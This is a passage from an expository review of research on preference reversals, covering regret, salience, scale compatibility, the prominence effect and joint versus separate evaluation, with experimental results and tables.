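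Another objection is that the payoff scheme might suppress cycles by encouraging people to be consistent. Most participants answered hypothetically, but a second group knew that the scheme would apply for real to 15% of them. Braga reports that the two groups' results did not differ, which counts against this objection.

A more awkward limitation is that the scheme rewards people for putting their prices in the right order but not for getting the amounts right. If the regretful person in the earlier example inflates both prices by half, to about $11.19 and $8.79, and X is $9, they will choose X over either bet. The test will then attribute the reversal to overpricing of the L bet, even though the person's underlying preferences are intransitive. Inflating both prices is unlikely to explain most of the results, because people priced the H bet too low in about a quarter of the diagnosed cases.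 Still, this limitation makes the 10% figure for intransitivity less exact than it looks.

Cox and Epstein (1989) avoided the independence and reduction problems in another way. They tested whether people decide differently between the same two bets when they choose one and when they price both concurrently. But people who price both bets concurrently see them together, as they do in a choice, so this method may remove part of the difference under study.

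Cubitt, Munro and Starmer (2004), in *Testing explanations of preference reversal*, later combined the ordinal scheme with real payments for everyone. When people valued bets in money, the results were much like those of Tversky and colleagues. When another group valued each bet as a chance of winning £10, the two kinds of reversal were about equally common. Cubitt and colleagues concluded that their results were inconsistent with all the best-known explanations from economists and with several from psychologists.

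### Cycles without any prices

If regret causes reversals, the same cycles should appear when nobody states a price. Loomes and colleagues tested this with 200 people, each of whom made every pairwise choice within five sets of three options. One set contained a 30% chance of £18, a 60% chance of £8 and a sure £4. For most sets, the three choices appeared on the same sheet and people could go back and change their answers, so they could notice a cycle and correct it. At the end, each person rolled a twenty-sided die to decide which of their twenty choices would determine their payment.

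Cycles in the direction that regret theory predicts made up 16.9% of the 1,000 sets of answers, and cycles in the other direction made up 3.5%. Of the 200 people, 98 cycled only in the predicted direction and 19 only in the other. Neither a pricing scheme nor a difference between choosing and pricing can explain this imbalance, because nobody priced anything. Holt's argument does not explain it either, because both cycles select each of the three options once and so produce the same overall lottery. A person who cares only about that lottery has no reason to favor one direction.

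The display may have contributed to the cycles. The researchers showed the options in a grid with one column for each group of winning tickets, so the £8 prize filled two columns and the £18 prize only one. Humphrey describes two rival explanations based on the display. One is framing, and the other is event-splitting, in which a prize gets more weight because it appears in more than one column. Starmer and Sugden reran the tests in 1998 and, according to Braga, found no effect of event-splitting. But when they showed each option on a separate strip, which makes it harder to compare payoffs ticket by ticket, cycles in the predicted direction became less common, though they still outnumbered cycles in the opposite direction. Regret may therefore matter mainly when the display makes such comparisons easy, which the pie charts used in many experiments on reversals do not.

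An earlier experiment by Loomes, Starmer and Sugden compared cycles and reversals directly. According to Braga, they divided 186 people into two equal groups. The first group only made choices, and produced 14 cycles in the predicted direction and 4 in the other. The second group both chose between the same bets and priced them, and produced 28 standard and 15 non-standard reversals.

These counts are not directly comparable, because a cycle shows up only if the sure sum falls between a person's two cash equivalents. The researchers therefore used the second group's prices to work out what those people would have chosen if procedure invariance held. The prices implied 11.75 cycles in the predicted direction and 6 in the other (equal values counted as fractions), close to the first group's counts. This experiment therefore showed no sign that pricing changed preferences.

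This result is hard to reconcile with the large amount of overpricing in Study 1, but the bets differed. The H bets in the choice experiments had winning chances of 60% to 80%, compared with 81% to 97% in most reversal experiments, and the imbalance between the two kinds of reversal was smaller than usual. Intransitive preferences may explain a good share of reversals with bets like these, but a much smaller share with the classic pairs.

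### Salience theory

Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer proposed a different explanation in 2012. In their salience theory, people pay most attention to the outcomes that contrast most sharply with the alternative, and treat those outcomes as more likely than they are. When someone chooses between the bets in the earlier example, they compare the L bet's $18 with the H bet's $10. When they price the L bet alone, they compare the $18 with nothing, so the prize stands out more. The H bet's prize also stands out more when that bet is priced alone, but the effect is larger for the L bet, and people overprice it.

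On this account, reversals happen because what people compare a bet with changes, so they should disappear if people price each bet with the other in mind. Bordalo and colleagues found some support for this in online experiments without real payments. López-Pérez and Spiegelman describe a later test that tracked people's eye movements while they priced one bet, sometimes with another bet on the screen. Looking at the other bet lowered the price people put on an L bet, but not enough to measurably change the rate of reversals.

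López-Pérez and Spiegelman tested a similar idea under the ordinal payoff scheme by making the other bet easier or harder to remember. In the baseline condition, people chose between the two bets in each pair and priced both, without a break between tasks. In a second condition, they spent 40 seconds on paid arithmetic after the first of the three tasks, which should have made its details harder to remember. In a third, they drew each bet on paper as it appeared and wrote down their answers. If reversals happen because people forget the other bet, they should have been more common with the arithmetic and rarer with the written record.

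The arithmetic made no significant difference. The written record significantly increased reversals, and 19% of the responses in that condition were standard reversals. The order of the tasks had little effect on standard reversals, but non-standard reversals rose from 5.8% to 9.6% when people priced the bets before choosing between them.

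## Scale compatibility: why money counts for more when the answer is in money

Tversky and colleagues attributed the overpricing of L bets to scale compatibility, the tendency to give more weight to an attribute that is measured in the same units as the answer. Prizes and prices are both in dollars, but chances of winning are not, so people give the prize more weight when they price a bet, which favors the bet with the larger prize.

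Slovic, Griffin and Tversky (1990) point out in *Compatibility Effects in Judgment and Choice* that engineers who design controls know a similar principle. Four burners in a square are easier to control with four knobs in a square than with four in a row. Slovic and colleagues give two reasons to expect a similar effect in judgment. First, converting a chance into dollars takes effort and can introduce errors, so the chance may influence the answer less. Second, the question may draw attention to whatever matches it. For example, people think more about shared features when judging how similar two countries are, and more about distinctive features when judging how different they are. This is why people could judge East and West Germany both more similar and more different than Sri Lanka and Nepal.

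### The contingent weighting model

The contingent weighting model turns this idea into a formula. Take a bet that gives a probability P of winning X dollars and otherwise pays nothing. According to the model:

- people choose the bet with the larger value of log P + a log X
- people put the higher price on the bet with the larger value of log P + b log X

Here a and b are the weights of the prize relative to the chance of winning. Scale compatibility means that b is larger than a. Comparing P × Xᵃ or P × Xᵇ gives the same rankings, so a and b are also called exponents. With an exponent of 1, the ranking follows expected value. A lower exponent favors bets that are likely to win, and a higher one favors bets with large prizes.

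Consider again the H bet with 28 chances in 36 of winning $10 and the L bet with 3 chances in 36 of winning $100. The H bet is about 9.3 times as likely to win, but the L bet's prize is 10 times as large. The H bet ranks first if the exponent is below

log(28/3) / log(100/10) ≈ 0.97

and the L bet ranks first if it is above. Someone with a = 0.8 and b = 1.1 will therefore choose the H bet and put a higher price on the L bet.

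| | Score of H bet | Score of L bet | Sure sum equal to H bet | Sure sum equal to L bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing (exponent 0.8) | 4.91 | 3.32 | $7.30 | $4.48 |
| Pricing (exponent 1.1) | 9.79 | 13.21 | $7.96 | $10.45 |

In the last two columns, a sure sum counts as a bet with a winning probability of 1. When choosing, this person would take any sure sum above $4.48 over the L bet, but they price the bet at $10.45. They also overprice the H bet, but only by about 9%.

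The model produces this difference without any special assumption about L bets. The price is (1/P)^(1/a − 1/b) times the sum that would match the bet in a choice. This factor is close to 1 when winning is nearly certain and grows as winning becomes less likely. Its logarithm is about 20 times larger for a 10% chance of winning than for a 90% chance.

Tversky and colleagues estimated a and b separately for each of 179 people who had chosen between and priced 18 pairs of bets. Each pair has its own threshold, like the 0.97 above, so each choice suggests whether the person's a lies above or below that threshold. The researchers picked the value of a that best fitted all of a person's choices, and the value of b that best fitted the order of their prices. They found that b was larger than a for 87% of people.

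This result adds little evidence beyond the reversals themselves. Anyone who favors L bets more often when pricing than when choosing will tend to have a higher b for pricing, whatever the reason. The model also measures only relative weight, so a higher b could mean that people give less weight to probability when they price, rather than more weight to money. Experiments that change the units provide stronger evidence for compatibility.

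### Predictions in dollars, grades and ranks

If shared units matter in general, they should also affect judgments that don't involve preferences. Slovic and colleagues gave 77 Stanford students a list of twelve large American companies, with each company's market value in 1986 and its rank by profit in 1987. Half of the students predicted each company's 1987 market value in dollars, and the other half predicted its rank by 1987 market value. Both groups had the same information and were predicting the same thing, so they should have put the companies in the same order.

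The two groups ordered some companies differently. For example, Chevron had a higher 1986 value than Dow Chemical ($18.0 billion against $15.5 billion), but Dow had the better profit rank (16th against 26th). On average, the dollar group predicted a higher value for Chevron, while the rank group predicted a better rank for Dow. Across the 21 pairs of companies with this kind of conflict, students favored the company with the higher 1986 value 72% of the time when they predicted dollars and 39% of the time when they predicted ranks.

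Differences in taste cannot explain this result, because the students were making predictions, with a $75 prize for the most accurate. Evaluation mode cannot explain it either, because both groups saw the same list.

The effect also appeared when the question didn't involve money. In a second study, 258 students at the University of Oregon predicted how ten students would do in a history course, based on a grade in one earlier course and a class rank in another. When the two conflicted, those who predicted grades favored the student with the higher grade 58% of the time, compared with 42% for those who predicted ranks.

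### Anchoring and adjustment

Compatibility could work through anchoring and adjustment, in which people start from a number they already have and adjust it too little. Someone pricing a 3 in 36 chance of $100 might start from $100, move down because they will probably lose, and stop too soon. With a 28 in 36 chance of $10, they need to adjust much less, which leaves less room for error. Lichtenstein and Slovic had used this reasoning to make their predictions for the casino.

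To test whether compatibility effects depend on anchoring, Slovic and colleagues removed the numerical answer. They showed 78 Stanford students pairs of the same imaginary students and asked one group which student would get the higher grade in history and the other which would get the higher rank. The grade group picked the student with the higher earlier grade 56% of the time, and the rank group 49%. The units still made a difference when people had no number to adjust, but the gap was 7 percentage points, compared with 16 when people predicted numbers. The comparison is rough, because different people did a somewhat different task, but it suggests that anchoring adds to the effect.

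Schkade and Johnson had people price and rate bets by moving a pointer along a scale, and recorded where they first set it. According to Slovic and colleagues, both the first and final settings were higher for the L bet when people priced and higher for the H bet when they rated. Anchoring can explain why the final answers stayed close to the first ones, but not why people started in different places. Slovic and colleagues suggest that compatibility determines the starting point. The price scale ran from zero to the bet's prize, whereas a rating scale from 0 to 100 looks like a scale of probabilities. On this view, compatibility and anchoring describe different steps of the same process.

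### Prizes that are not money

If shared units inflate the prices of L bets, reversals should become less common when the prize is something other than money. Slovic and colleagues tested this by asking 248 students to choose between the bets in six pairs and to price each bet. Three pairs had cash prizes. The other three had non-cash prizes, with bets such as a 92% chance of a free weekend on the Oregon coast or an 8% chance of a free week in Hawaii.

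The students chose the H bet about equally often in both sets, 63% of the time for cash and 66% for other prizes. But they priced the H bet higher only 33% of the time for cash, compared with 54% for other prizes. Standard reversals fell from 41% for cash to 24% for other prizes.

Only the prices changed, as scale compatibility predicts. However, there were only three pairs of each kind, and they differed in their probabilities and the value of their prizes. The reversal rates also overlapped slightly, since one pair with movie passes produced reversals 30% of the time and one cash pair 29%. Slovic and colleagues did not expect reversals to disappear, because people can still estimate what a trip to Hawaii costs.

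### Filling in a chance or a prize

Matching allows a more direct test, because the researcher can ask for the answer as a probability or as an amount of money. Slovic and colleagues used pairs of bets such as 33 chances in 36 of winning $50 and 18 chances in 36 of winning $125. Some people filled in a missing probability and others a missing prize, and each answer implied a preference between the original bets.

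Scale compatibility predicts that people will favor the H bet more when they fill in a probability than when they fill in a prize. Across 12 pairs and 200 people, matching responses favored the H bet 73% of the time when people filled in probabilities and 49% when they filled in prizes. Both groups saw both bets and answered with a number, so neither evaluation mode nor the difference between choosing and giving a number can explain the gap.

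Everyone also chose between the bets and priced them. Half of the pairs had small prizes, and the other half had the same probabilities but prizes about 25 times as large.

| Share favoring the H bet | Small prizes | Large prizes |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | 71% | 80% |
| Matching with probabilities | 72% | 74% |
| Matching with prizes | 50% | 48% |
| Pricing | 29% | 56% |

The last row is a problem for the contingent weighting model. The model's threshold depends on the prizes only through their ratio, so multiplying both by 25 should not change how people rank the bets. Yet people priced the H bet higher almost twice as often when the prizes were large. The principle of compatibility could still hold, but the model's formula would have to change.

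### Payments at different dates

Shared units should also matter when there is no risk. Tversky and colleagues tested this with delayed payments, such as $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years. The 169 participants chose between the payments in four such pairs and stated the smallest immediate sum they would accept in exchange for each payment. They chose the sooner payment 74% of the time but priced it higher only 25% of the time. In 52% of cases they chose the sooner payment and priced the later one higher, and in 3% they did the opposite. As with bets, the main cause was overpricing, here of the later payment.

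Seeing the payments together when choosing but one at a time when pricing probably did not cause the reversals. If a large sum looks more impressive on its own, people should also favor the larger, later payment when they rate payments one at a time. The researchers had another 184 people choose between the same payments and rate each one separately for attractiveness, from 0 to 20. These people rated the sooner payment higher 76% of the time and chose it 75% of the time. Only 11% of cases showed a reversal between choice and rating.

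This is good evidence that evaluation mode was not the main cause of these reversals. Evaluation mode could still matter more for attributes that are harder to judge alone than a sum of money or a date.

The evidence from bets is similar. *Attention and salience in preference reversals* (Alós-Ferrer and Ritschel, 2022), which includes the eye-tracking test of salience theory, also includes an online experiment with 256 people. Showing them a second bet during pricing did not measurably change the rate of reversals.

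*Preference reversal in intertemporal decision making* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extends the delayed-payment result to losses. In the study, 98 students chose between each pair twice and also stated how much they would pay to receive each gain or avoid each loss. With gains, they chose the smaller, sooner payment both times in 74% of pairs but offered more for it in only 31%. With losses, they chose the smaller, sooner loss both times in 25% of pairs but offered less to avoid it in 62%, which implies that they minded it less. Pricing therefore favored the larger, later gain and the smaller, sooner loss, as expected if the amount of money counts for more in pricing, but not if pricing simply makes people favor the later option.

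### Where people look

The attention explanation predicts that people look at prizes more, relative to probabilities, when they price than when they choose. Kim, Seligman and Kable (2012), in *Preference Reversals in Decision Making Under Risk*, tested this by tracking the eyes of 24 people, who each made 100 choices and stated 100 prices. The researchers counted fixations, the brief pauses in which the eye rests on one spot. They included only fixations on the left-hand bet because it appeared in both tasks. On average, people looked at the probability 4.3 times and the prize 3.9 times when choosing, and at the probability 6.1 times and the prize 6.7 times when pricing.

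Kim and colleagues also estimated exponents like those in the contingent weighting model. The averages were 0.77 for choices and 1.03 for prices, so a person with these exponents would reverse on the $10 and $100 bets above. But fixations are a crude measure of weight. Whichever number was on top got about 0.9 more fixations than the one below it, which is larger than either difference between prize and probability.

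Alós-Ferrer, Jaudas and Ritschel (2021), in *Attentional shifts and preference reversals*, compared pricing bets with ranking them, which did not require an answer in money. Thirty students priced bets, and another 29 ranked them six at a time. The average ratio of fixations on prizes to fixations on probabilities was 1.42 for pricing and 0.73 for ranking. When students chose an H bet over an L bet, those in the pricing group priced the L bet higher 47% of the time, while those in the ranking group ranked it higher 9% of the time.

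The ranking group saw six bets at once and the pricing group saw one, so the screens differed as well as the question. The researchers repeated their analysis excluding eye movements between bets and got the same result. They also describe an earlier experiment by Rubaltelli, Dickert and Slovic, in which people who priced gambles looked more at outcomes than at probabilities, while people who rated the gambles' attractiveness looked about equally at both.

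These experiments show that attention shifts toward money when people state prices, but not that the shift causes the overpricing. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues used a separate set of choices to estimate how much each bet was worth to each student. By this measure, students overpriced L bets by €4.41 on average and H bets by €1.18. Each extra fixation on an L bet's prize was associated with a price about 3.4 cents higher. With about nine such fixations per bet, this comes to roughly 30 cents, or 7% of the overpricing of L bets. Fixations on the L bet's probability were also associated with higher prices, which would be unexpected if only attention to money mattered.

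Gaze also explains little of the preference reversals with delayed payments. Zhou, Li and Liu (2021), in *Visual attention and time preference reversals*, ran two studies, with 60 and 110 students. In both, students spent about 51% of their time looking at the options on the amounts of money when they chose, and 63% when they priced. This shift accounted statistically for about a tenth of the difference between choices and prices in the larger study, and only about a hundredth in the smaller one. Attention could still matter more, since people can think about a number without looking at it, but eye-tracking has not confirmed that it does.

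### A question about money without a number

Pricing, unlike choosing, makes people think in terms of money and produce a number. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Scale or Output Format*, separated these two differences by adding a third task, in which people picked which of two delayed payments they would bid more for. This task made people think in terms of money but answer with a choice. All 53 students did all three tasks on different days.

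| | Favored the later payment | Share of gaze on money |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the preferred payment | 28.8% | 51% |
| Picking the payment they would bid more for | 30.4% | 52% |
| Stating a bid for each payment | 52.6% | 64% |

When students picked the payment they would bid more for, the results were almost the same as in an ordinary choice. They still seem to have considered what they would bid, rather than ignoring the wording and picking the payment they liked better. Students who favored the later payment often in this task also tended to do so in their bids (a correlation of 0.75), and the link with their ordinary choices was much weaker (0.34).

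The researchers conclude that the reversal comes from having to state a quantity, not from the money scale, since thinking about money was not enough to produce it. People may think in a more calculating way when they need a number than when they only have to pick an option. Anchoring would also explain the result, because people who do not have to state a price do not need to start from the payment and adjust it. In the experiment on grades, however, units did slightly affect non-numerical answers.

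Pricing is also harder than choosing, so some reversals may be mistakes that more effort would prevent. *Using Eye-Tracking Techniques to Understand the Role of Attention* reports that people whose prices agreed with their choices more often also made more fixations when they valued the bets, but not when they chose. Looking more may help people settle on a consistent answer if they are unsure what a bet is worth. On a simple attention account, by contrast, looking more at an L bet should make its price worse.

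### What compatibility leaves unexplained

Researchers have no independent way to measure how compatible an attribute is with an answer. Slovic and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that in many cases it is obvious which attribute is more compatible. For example, a value in dollars matches a prediction in dollars better than a rank does. Compatibility is harder to judge for ratings. Goldstein and Einhorn found that people favored H bets more when they rated them than when they chose, and Slovic and colleagues suggest that this is because a bounded rating scale resembles probability. That is plausible, but researchers could easily find some resemblance after seeing almost any result.

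Rankings are also hard to explain by compatibility. A rank from one to six shares no units with a prize or a probability, so compatibility gives no reason for rankings to differ from choices. Yet the students in the experiment by Alós-Ferrer and colleagues ranked the L bet higher in 25% of pairs and chose it in 33%.

Shared units also cannot explain why selling prices produced a larger imbalance than buying prices in the early experiments, since both are in dollars. If b is larger than a, the model never produces a price that is too low, yet people had underpriced the H bet in about a quarter of the reversals that Tversky and colleagues diagnosed.

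Compatibility alone can't explain people's choices in the matching experiment, and this is its most important gap. A choice is in neither dollars nor probabilities, so compatibility predicts a result about halfway between the two kinds of matching, with people choosing the H bet roughly 61% of the time. They chose it 76% of the time, slightly more often than they favored it when filling in probabilities. Slovic and colleagues concluded that a second influence, the prominence effect, makes people favor the H bet when they choose. This effect may be larger than compatibility in decisions without risk. *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* reports that in those decisions, the difference between qualitative tasks, such as choosing, and quantitative ones, such as matching, had a much stronger effect than shared units did.

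## The prominence effect: why choice favours the most important attribute

The evidence for the prominence effect goes back to experiments in which people chose between options they had judged equally good. Slovic (1974), in *Consistency of Choice Between Equally-Valued Alternatives*, an early version of a 1975 article, predicted that people would take the option that was better on the more important attribute, because that choice is easy to make and justify. Most theories of choice at the time implied that they would choose more or less at random.

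### Choosing between equals

In Slovic's first experiment, 41 male students at the University of Michigan saw the batting averages and home runs of two baseball players, with one of the four numbers missing. Each student filled in the value that would make the players equally valuable to their teams. Three weeks later the students ranked these two players along with two others, and they did so again a week after that. If they had ranked the matched players at random, about 10 students would have put the one with the better batting average ahead both times. Instead, 22 did, and only 6 put the player with more home runs ahead both times.

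In the second experiment, 101 students at the University of Oregon considered ten pairs of options. One pair was two gift packages, such as $10 in cash with $32 in coupons and $20 in cash with $18 in coupons. The students first matched the options, then chose between them later in the same session. A week later, they said how important each attribute was and chose again. On average, 78% of first choices favored the option better on the attribute the student considered more important. The figure ranged from 64% for athletes described by chin-ups and sit-ups to 88% for the gift packages, and it tended to be higher when the attributes differed more in importance. Students made the same choice in both sessions 80% of the time.

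These results depend on the matches being accurate. If people give too little weight to the important attribute when they fill in a number, the options are not really equal, and people may be correcting the mistake when they later choose. Slovic tried two ways around this problem.

The first was to find equal options without asking for a missing number. Fourteen smokers worked out which combinations of cigarettes and money they would accept in place of a reference bundle, narrowing the range until they could draw a curve through bundles they found equally good. Part of their pay depended on these answers. Slovic dropped five people whose curves depended heavily on the reference bundle. Of the other nine, five later clearly tended to choose the bundle with more money, one mostly chose more cigarettes, and three had no significant tendency either way. These results support the prediction only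 weakly.

The second was to state that the options were equal. Slovic told 11 employees of the Oregon Research Institute that one typist's advantage in quality exactly offset another's advantage in speed, and 10 of them picked the typist with better quality. Of six more employees who answered in a recorded interview, five picked quality and one refused to choose. But the interviews suggest that some people did not accept that the typists were equal. One woman supposed that the neater typist would bring more imagination to the job, and kept to her choice after the experimenter objected that this broadened the typist's advantage. People may make a hard choice easier by persuading themselves that one option is better.

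### Lives and costs

Tversky, Sattath and Slovic showed in 1988 that a preference for the more important attribute can do much more than break ties. In one of their problems, about 600 people a year die in traffic accidents in Israel, and the government is considering two safety programs.

| | Expected deaths per year | Cost per year | Favored in choice | Favored in matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
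| Program X | 500 | $55 million | 67% | 4% |
| Program Y | 570 | $12 million | 33% | 96% |

Some people chose between the programs, and others did a matching task, filling in one missing number of the four to make the programs equally good. Slovic explains in *The Construction of Preference* that someone who answered that X would be as good as Y at a cost of $40 million counted as favoring Y, because X actually costs $55 million. Nearly all the matches implied a definite preference for Y, so if importance only broke ties, hardly anyone should have chosen X. In every other problem the researchers tried, the more important attribute also had more weight in choice than in matching.

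Program X prevents 70 more deaths than Y and costs $43 million more, or about $614,000 for each additional death prevented. In matching, people must decide how much money would make up for those 70 deaths. Someone who answers $40 million values preventing 70 deaths at $28 million, or $400,000 each.

A person can choose without an exchange rate between lives and money, by reasoning that lives matter more and that X saves more of them. This is a lexicographic rule, named after the way a dictionary orders words. The person compares the options on the most important attribute and considers the next one only if they tie. Slovic's original prediction drew on a similar model by Tversky, called elimination by aspects. Someone choosing a car might first rule out every car without automatic transmission, then every car over $4,000, and so on until one remains.

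Tversky, Sattath and Slovic argued that choosing requires people to rank the options, so they give more weight to which one is better on the main attribute, while matching requires them to give an amount, so they have to consider how much better it is. They did not claim that people follow a lexicographic rule strictly, and a third of those who chose between the safety programs picked Y.

### The kind of answer or the goal of the task

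Fischer and Hawkins called this idea strategy compatibility, meaning that people reason qualitatively in qualitative tasks and quantitatively in quantitative ones. Their article *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* extended the comparison beyond choice and matching. People favored the option that was better on the most important attribute more often when choosing or judging the strength of their preference than when matching options or stating equivalent sums of money. Ratings fell between these two groups of tasks.

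The result for ratings helps to separate strategy compatibility from scale compatibility. A rating of a product from 1 to 9 is in neither dollars nor units of quality, so scale compatibility gives no reason for ratings to differ from choices. Under strategy compatibility, ratings could well fall between choice and matching, because giving a number encourages people to consider amounts but doesn't require them to say how much of one attribute makes up for another.

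Fischer, Carmon and colleagues (1999), in *Goal-based construction of preferences*, proposed that people give the most important attribute more weight when their goal is to tell options apart than when it is to make them equal. The two accounts make the same predictions about ordinary choice and ordinary matching, but a method called choice-based matching can distinguish between them. The researcher offers a series of choices and adjusts one value until the person finds the options equally good, so every answer is a choice but the goal is to make the options equal.

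| Task | Weight of the main attribute under strategy compatibility | Weight under the goal account |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing | High | High |
| Matching by filling in a number | Low | Low |
| Matching through a series of choices | High | Low |
| Rating | In between | No clear prediction |

Fischer and colleagues report that three studies strongly supported the goal account and cast doubt on its competitors. Slovic's earlier study of smokers also provides some evidence for it. The smokers drew their curves by deciding which bundles they would accept, which is a kind of choice, yet five of the nine gave money more weight when they later chose between bundles on the same curve.

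The goal account applies less clearly to ratings, because someone who rates a single option is not obviously trying to separate it from another or to make the two equal. On this account, if people rate several options to find the best, their ratings should resemble choices. Strategy compatibility gives no reason to expect the purpose of a rating to matter.

### When prominence and shared units combine

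Prominence and scale compatibility can both contribute to the standard reversal with bets. If people regard the chance of winning as the most important attribute, prominence makes them more likely to choose the H bet, while scale compatibility raises the price they put on the L bet relative to the H bet.

When people fill in a missing probability, the effects work against each other, because matching reduces the weight of the main attribute but answering with a probability increases it. This would explain why people in the matching experiment with bets favored the H bet almost as often when they filled in probabilities as when they chose. If the effects add up, those results imply that prominence shifted choices by about 15 percentage points and shared units shifted matches by about 12.

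Similar reversals occur with goods other than bets. Slovic describes an experiment by Irwin and colleagues (1993) in which 41% of people chose an improvement in air quality over a better computer but put a higher price on the computer. Slovic suggests that choosing makes people think of reasons, and their reasons for wanting clean air are nobler. Pricing makes them think of what things cost, and a computer has a familiar market price.

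The gap between matching and choice should therefore depend on which number the researcher leaves blank. In the road-safety problem, filling in a cost should give money extra weight and widen the gap, while filling in a number of deaths should narrow it. In his early experiments, Slovic varied the missing number across four groups so that the bias from shared units would not always favour the same attribute.

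### A replication and a failure

Persson, Erlandsson and colleagues (2022), in *The prominence effect in health-care priority setting*, repeated Slovic's design with 1,217 members of the Swedish public and 131 people from an international network on health priorities. In one scenario, about 1,000 cancer patients needed treatment. The first treatment cost 1,000,000 Swedish kronor per patient and killed 1% of recipients. The second killed nobody. Participants gave the cost that would make the two equally attractive. The other scenario involved a 2% risk of paralysis. Later in the survey, participants chose between the treatments at the costs they had given.

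Across the two scenarios, 92% of the public's choices and 84% of the experts' choices were for the safer treatment. Work experience in health care made little difference among the public, and experts who had worked on setting priorities chose much like the other experts. The effect therefore does not depend on unfamiliarity with such decisions.

However, the percentages probably overstate prominence. Everyone filled in a cost, and answering in money could have led them to give money too much weight and state too low a cost for the safer treatment. That treatment would then have looked like a bargain when they had to choose. Persson and colleagues consider a biased match unlikely, but their design cannot rule it out. They also note that avoiding a risk completely is an especially persuasive reason, so the effect might be weaker for a choice between risks of 1% and 2%. Because they did not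 raise the cost further, the study measures how many people departed from their stated exchange rate but not how far from it they would have gone.

Huber, Ariely and Fischer (2002), in *Expressing Preferences in a Principal-Agent Task*, looked for the same effect in people deciding on someone else's behalf and did not find it. They asked 80 business students to evaluate ski trips for an imaginary company. Each trip had five attributes, such as price and the quality of the slopes, and a bar chart showed how much the company valued each. After some training, the students rated single trips, chose among three, and filled in a missing value to make two trips equal. They earned more if their answers fitted the company's values. Because those values were known, the researchers could measure how far each kind of answer departed from the correct weights, which is impossible when people express their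 own preferences.

| Error in the weight of the most important attribute | Choice | Rating | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study (80 students) | −7% | −9% | +46% |
| Second study (60 students, more complex values) | −9% | −21% | +23% |

Prominence should have produced a positive error in choice, but the errors were slightly negative and not statistically significant. The large errors in matching fit scale compatibility, because students always filled in a value of the most important attribute. Huber and colleagues point out that, unlike earlier tasks, theirs had five attributes instead of two, gave students the values to apply, and kept the chart of those values in view. Any of these differences could have removed the effect. The last two suggest that prominence arises when people have to work out how much each attribute matters to them, and that choosing does not by itself prevent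 them from making trade-offs.

### Which answer should guide policy

Choices and matches lead to opposite conclusions about whether the public prefers safety program X or Y. One argument for relying on choices is that officials have to choose between programs and then defend the decision. Anyone can understand the reason that X saves more lives, whereas defending Y requires putting a price on a life. Another argument is that many people cannot or will not state such a price. In the Swedish cancer scenario, 46% of the public said that the safer treatment would have to cost no more than the riskier one for the two to be equally attractive. Persson and colleagues excluded these answers as inconsistent and believe that most were protests against the question. Their estimate of the exchange rate between money and safety is therefore based on only about half of the sample.

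The main argument against relying on choices is that they can leave out what else the money could achieve. Suppose four regions each have 600 road deaths a year and could adopt either program. Running X in one region costs $55 million and prevents 100 deaths. Running Y in all four costs $48 million and prevents 120. An official who always picks the program that saves more lives in each region will run out of money sooner and save fewer people overall. Gustav Tinghög, a researcher on the Swedish study, makes this point in a press release from the science news service idw, saying that the aim is to get as much health as possible from limited resources, not to put a price on a life.

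In an example from Slovic, more than 12,000 firms adopted Zero Defects, a program that made the quality of work a primary goal. Many found that as quality rose, productivity fell, deadlines slipped and more goods were scrapped. A high percentage of them dropped the program. Quality was easy to defend as a goal, but the firms had given too little thought to what they would have to give up for it.

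This argument is weaker when the money has no other life-saving use. The decision then depends on whether preventing a death is worth $614,000, and a person who filled in a lower figure might well reconsider after seeing what it implies. The ski-trip experiment also suggests that matching in money is biased toward money. Huber and colleagues conclude that if employees state the dollar value of a new health benefit, the figure will probably be too low. But if employees price two benefits, the bias affects both, so the comparison should still be accurate.

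Matching is therefore more useful for comparing programs than for setting a budget, at least when the missing value is in a unit that none of the competing benefits shares. For the decision itself, Persson and colleagues recommend a structured process that sets out what each option would displace, so that officials must justify what they give up as well as what they choose.

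## Joint and separate evaluation

In most of the reversals described so far, people give two different kinds of answer, such as a choice and a price. In a joint–separate reversal, the kind of answer stays the same, and the ranking depends on whether people see the options together or one at a time. Scale compatibility can't explain this, because the units of the answer don't change.

### Two music dictionaries

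In Hsee's dictionary experiment, 116 students in Chicago imagined they were studying music and planned to spend between $10 and $50 at a used book store. Those who saw only one dictionary assumed it was the only one in the store. *Evaluability (and Cheap Holiday Shopping)*, on Read the Sequences, lists the average prices.

| Entries | Condition | Average price, both in view | Average price, seen alone |
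|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | Torn cover, otherwise like new | $27 | $20 |
| 10,000 | Like new | $19 | $24 |

Hsee explains the reversal with the evaluability hypothesis. Most students don't know how many entries a music dictionary usually has, so those who see only one dictionary can't tell whether 10,000 or 20,000 entries is a lot, and the number has little effect on the price they give. They do know that a torn cover is bad, so they price the dictionary mainly on its condition. When they see both dictionaries, they can tell that one has twice as many entries, and the number matters more. The comparison changes the influence of the cover less, because the cover was already easy to judge. If the number of entries gains enough influence, the ranking reverses.

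The hypothesis therefore predicts the direction of a reversal. The option that is better on the hard-to-judge attribute should do better in joint evaluation, and the option that is better on the easy-to-judge one should do better in separate evaluation.

The $4 difference between the groups of students who saw only one dictionary was not statistically significant at the usual level (p = 0.1), but the change between separate and joint evaluation was clearly significant.

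### What makes an attribute hard to judge

People can understand an attribute perfectly and still find it hard to judge. A traveler knows what $50 is, for example, but can't say whether $50 a night is cheap without knowing local hotel prices.

Hsee and colleagues tested how this kind of knowledge affects judgment by asking 294 students to rate a foreign university applicant's potential from 0 to 10. Each student saw one score from an unfamiliar exam. The table shows the average ratings.

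| What students knew about the exam | Score 1,100 | Score 1,200 | Score 1,300 | Score 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only that higher is better | 5.13 | 5.20 | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| The average is 1,250 | 4.56 | 4.71 | 6.40 | 6.84 |
| The worst score is 1,100 and the best is 1,400 | 3.04 | 3.98 | 6.52 | 8.30 |

Students who had no other information rated the worst score nearly the same as the best. Those who knew the average mostly distinguished scores above it from scores below it. Only those who knew the range gave clearly different ratings to all four scores.

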